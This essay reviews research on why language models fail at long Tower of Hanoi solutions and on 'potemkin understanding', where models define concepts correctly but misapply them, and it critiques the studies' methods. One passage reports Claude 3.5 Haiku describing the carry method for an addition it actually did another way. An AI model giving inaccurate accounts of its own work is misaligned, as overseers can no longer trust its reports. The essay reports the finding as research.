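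*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 on the first $c$ moves of the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi solution, with the disks relabelled at random so that a memorised list would be useless. The prompt also explained that the position of the last 1 in the move's binary number, counting from the right, identifies the disk to move. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, for example, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still fell sharply as $c$ grew.

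They explain the fall as a build-up of small errors in how the model picks out the relevant parts of a long text. The model goes wrong once the total error crosses a threshold. In one simple case of their formula, the chance of a correct answer is

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

where $r$ reflects how noisy the model is. The table compares this with a constant error rate for two invented models that both score 90% at 100 moves.

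| Moves | Constant error rate | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 90% | 90% |
| 200 | 81% | 44% |
| 400 | 66% | 13% |

So a model can be nearly perfect on short puzzles and fail most long ones while following the same rule throughout, which means a sudden drop in accuracy isn't good evidence that the model lacked the rule.

Raju and Netrapalli's formula fits most of their data well, across eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, while a constant error rate does not. This doesn't prove that they have found the cause of the errors. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro's addition of long numbers until the prompt made the model use one fixed method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model had been switching methods as the numbers got longer. A model might also switch methods in the Tower of Hanoi as the number of disks grows. Its failures on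 large puzzles could then come from abandoning the correct rule, which is a different problem from making mistakes while applying it.

Testers could distinguish knowing the rule from applying it over many moves without error by asking for one move at a time, from random points along the solution, and scoring each one separately. There are usually three legal moves, and only one is correct. A solver that is 99.9% reliable on each move would get ten such questions right 99% of the time, while one guessing among the legal moves would do so once in 59,049 attempts. Using the relabelled disks would help rule out recall.

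### Later models on long puzzles

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, each at several levels of difficulty. On Tower of Hanoi, all six solved the first two levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. GPT-5 Pro failed the fourth level, although it had the best overall results, with about 80% of its answers correct. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro also did far better on River Crossing than the other four models.

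Utsho and colleagues expected a model that follows an algorithm to get worse gradually, and took sudden drops as a sign of shallow pattern-matching. Under the error model above, however, performance would drop suddenly even for a language model that follows the algorithm. They also seem to record only one outcome for each model, puzzle and level, so a model that would solve a level a third of the time would usually be recorded as failing it. More usefully, they observed that models often stated the rules correctly and then broke them.

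*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar weakness in newer models, Sol and Opus, on a different task with long chains of steps. Without tools, each got 3 of 100 problems right at a depth of 127, and at most 1 of 100 at 255. When the models could write and run code, accuracy on deep problems reached 88%. A low score without tools is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can solve the problem with them.

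### Defining a concept and using it

In Tower of Hanoi, a model that knows the rule can fail to apply it because the task is long. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines short tasks for the same gap between knowing a rule and applying it. Asked to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, GPT-4o correctly said that alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft". Asked whether those words rhyme, it said no.

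Mancoridis and colleagues start from how exams work for people. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will define a haiku wrongly and also write haikus wrongly. Because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways, a handful of good questions can reveal whether someone understands one. The researchers call such a set of questions a keystone. A model that answers the keystone correctly but still gets the concept wrong elsewhere has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages of Russian legend.

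The Potemkin study used definitions as the keystone for 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the study of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases. Seven models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to judge whether examples were genuine, write an example under set constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The table gives the share of wrong answers on these three tasks.

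| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit | Generate, game theory only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% | 56% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 100% |
| All | 27.5% | 40% | 40% | – |

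The classification figures are half the published "potemkin rates" because Mancoridis and colleagues double the error rate on yes-or-no questions, so that random guessing scores 100%. A reader could easily mistake their overall rate of 55% for the share of wrong answers.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The generation scores use one answer from each model per concept, so the last column is based on at most nine answers per model.

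Some of the tasks also required much more than understanding the concept. One game-theory task was to build a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. A student could understand that idea and still make a mistake building the table. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every game-theory generation task but classified 82% of the game-theory examples correctly, so it evidently had some grasp of the concepts.

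One constraint in the published list looks impossible to meet, because it requires a table for a symmetric game in which no payoff appears twice, counting both players. In a symmetric game, swapping the players' roles swaps their payoffs, so every payoff must appear at least twice. A model given this constraint could not pass, like the models given six pairs and a three-seat boat. The constraint affects only one of the nine game-theory concepts, so it can't explain most of the failures.

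The results for biases show the opposite pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes in generating or editing examples of biases. But when it had to classify whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a particular bias, its answer differed 31% of the time from the answer key, which was the majority view of three psychologists. Some of those posts are probably open to more than one reading.

Mancoridis and colleagues give no human scores for these tasks. They argue from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the same mistakes, which is convincing for "out" and "soft" but less so for payoff tables. They also tried a stricter keystone that added some classification questions to the definition, which improved results only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten further questions correctly. A model that is right 90% of the time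 would pass that test only 35% of the time, because the chance of an error grows with each question, just as it grows with each move for a reliable solver at ten disks.

### Does a model agree with itself?

A model might misapply a concept because its idea of the concept is consistent but mistaken, or because its answers conflict with each other. To distinguish these cases, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model, in a separate conversation, to classify what it had written.

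On average, the two answers conflicted 11% of the time. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and 30.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5% for o3-mini, both reasoning models. More consistent models were not always more accurate. In game theory, Claude contradicted itself about half the time, no better than chance, yet had the best generation score. Gemini 2.0 Flash contradicted itself only 8% of the time but failed every generation task.

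In another test, the models took exam questions they had answered correctly, wrote related questions, answered those, and graded their own answers. They also graded versions of the answers in which they had tried to insert a subtle error. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model might also approve its own wrong answers. But it is a lower bound only if every wrong grade reflects a misunderstood concept, and some could come from a slip in arithmetic or an inserted error that wasn't really an error.

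The models also rank differently for coherence on the two tests. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the worst at classifying their own examples but among the best three at grading their own answers, while o3-mini was the best at classifying but in the lower half at grading. This is a reason to report the scores separately, as with AutumnBench's tests.

### When explaining and doing come apart

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) object to the word "potemkin" because it implies nothing is behind the front. GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and spot its own mistake, so it had some of the relevant knowledge. They argue that a language model contains many mechanisms working in parallel, and that a sound one may stay inactive, receive the wrong information, run out of computation or be overridden by a worse one. In one experiment they cite, researchers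 strengthened the reliable mechanisms for balancing brackets, and accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100%. But nobody has examined GPT-4o's internal mechanisms to see which of these explanations accounts for its failure on the poem, and the model may have lacked a mechanism for writing to a rhyme scheme.

A model can also do a task correctly but misdescribe how it did it. When asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku got 95 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how, it described the school method of carrying the one, which it hadn't used. Someone who graded only the explanation would see that the model knew the school method, but would wrongly conclude that it adds that way. The rules that models stated for grid puzzles may also not be the rules they used.

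The gap between knowing and applying depends heavily on the test. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what characters in a story know or believe with how well they use that to predict or judge behaviour. On the SimpleToM benchmark, a Llama model scored 99.4% on recognition and 27.5% on application. On OpenToM, the gaps were at most 8.5 percentage points. On DynToM, the gap was reversed for a Qwen model, which scored 7.3 points higher on reasoning about how mental states change than on identifying them.

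A correct definition is therefore much better evidence that a model can define a concept than that it can use it. A model that follows a rhyme scheme correctly in one poem may also be unable to explain how. If the poem is wrong, the model may lack the concept, or it may have the concept but not have used it. Testers can investigate by asking the model to check each rhyme before it answers, without telling it which words to use. If the next poems rhyme, the model already had the knowledge it needed. If they don't, testers could supply a list of rhyming words and see whether the model can at least put them in the right places.
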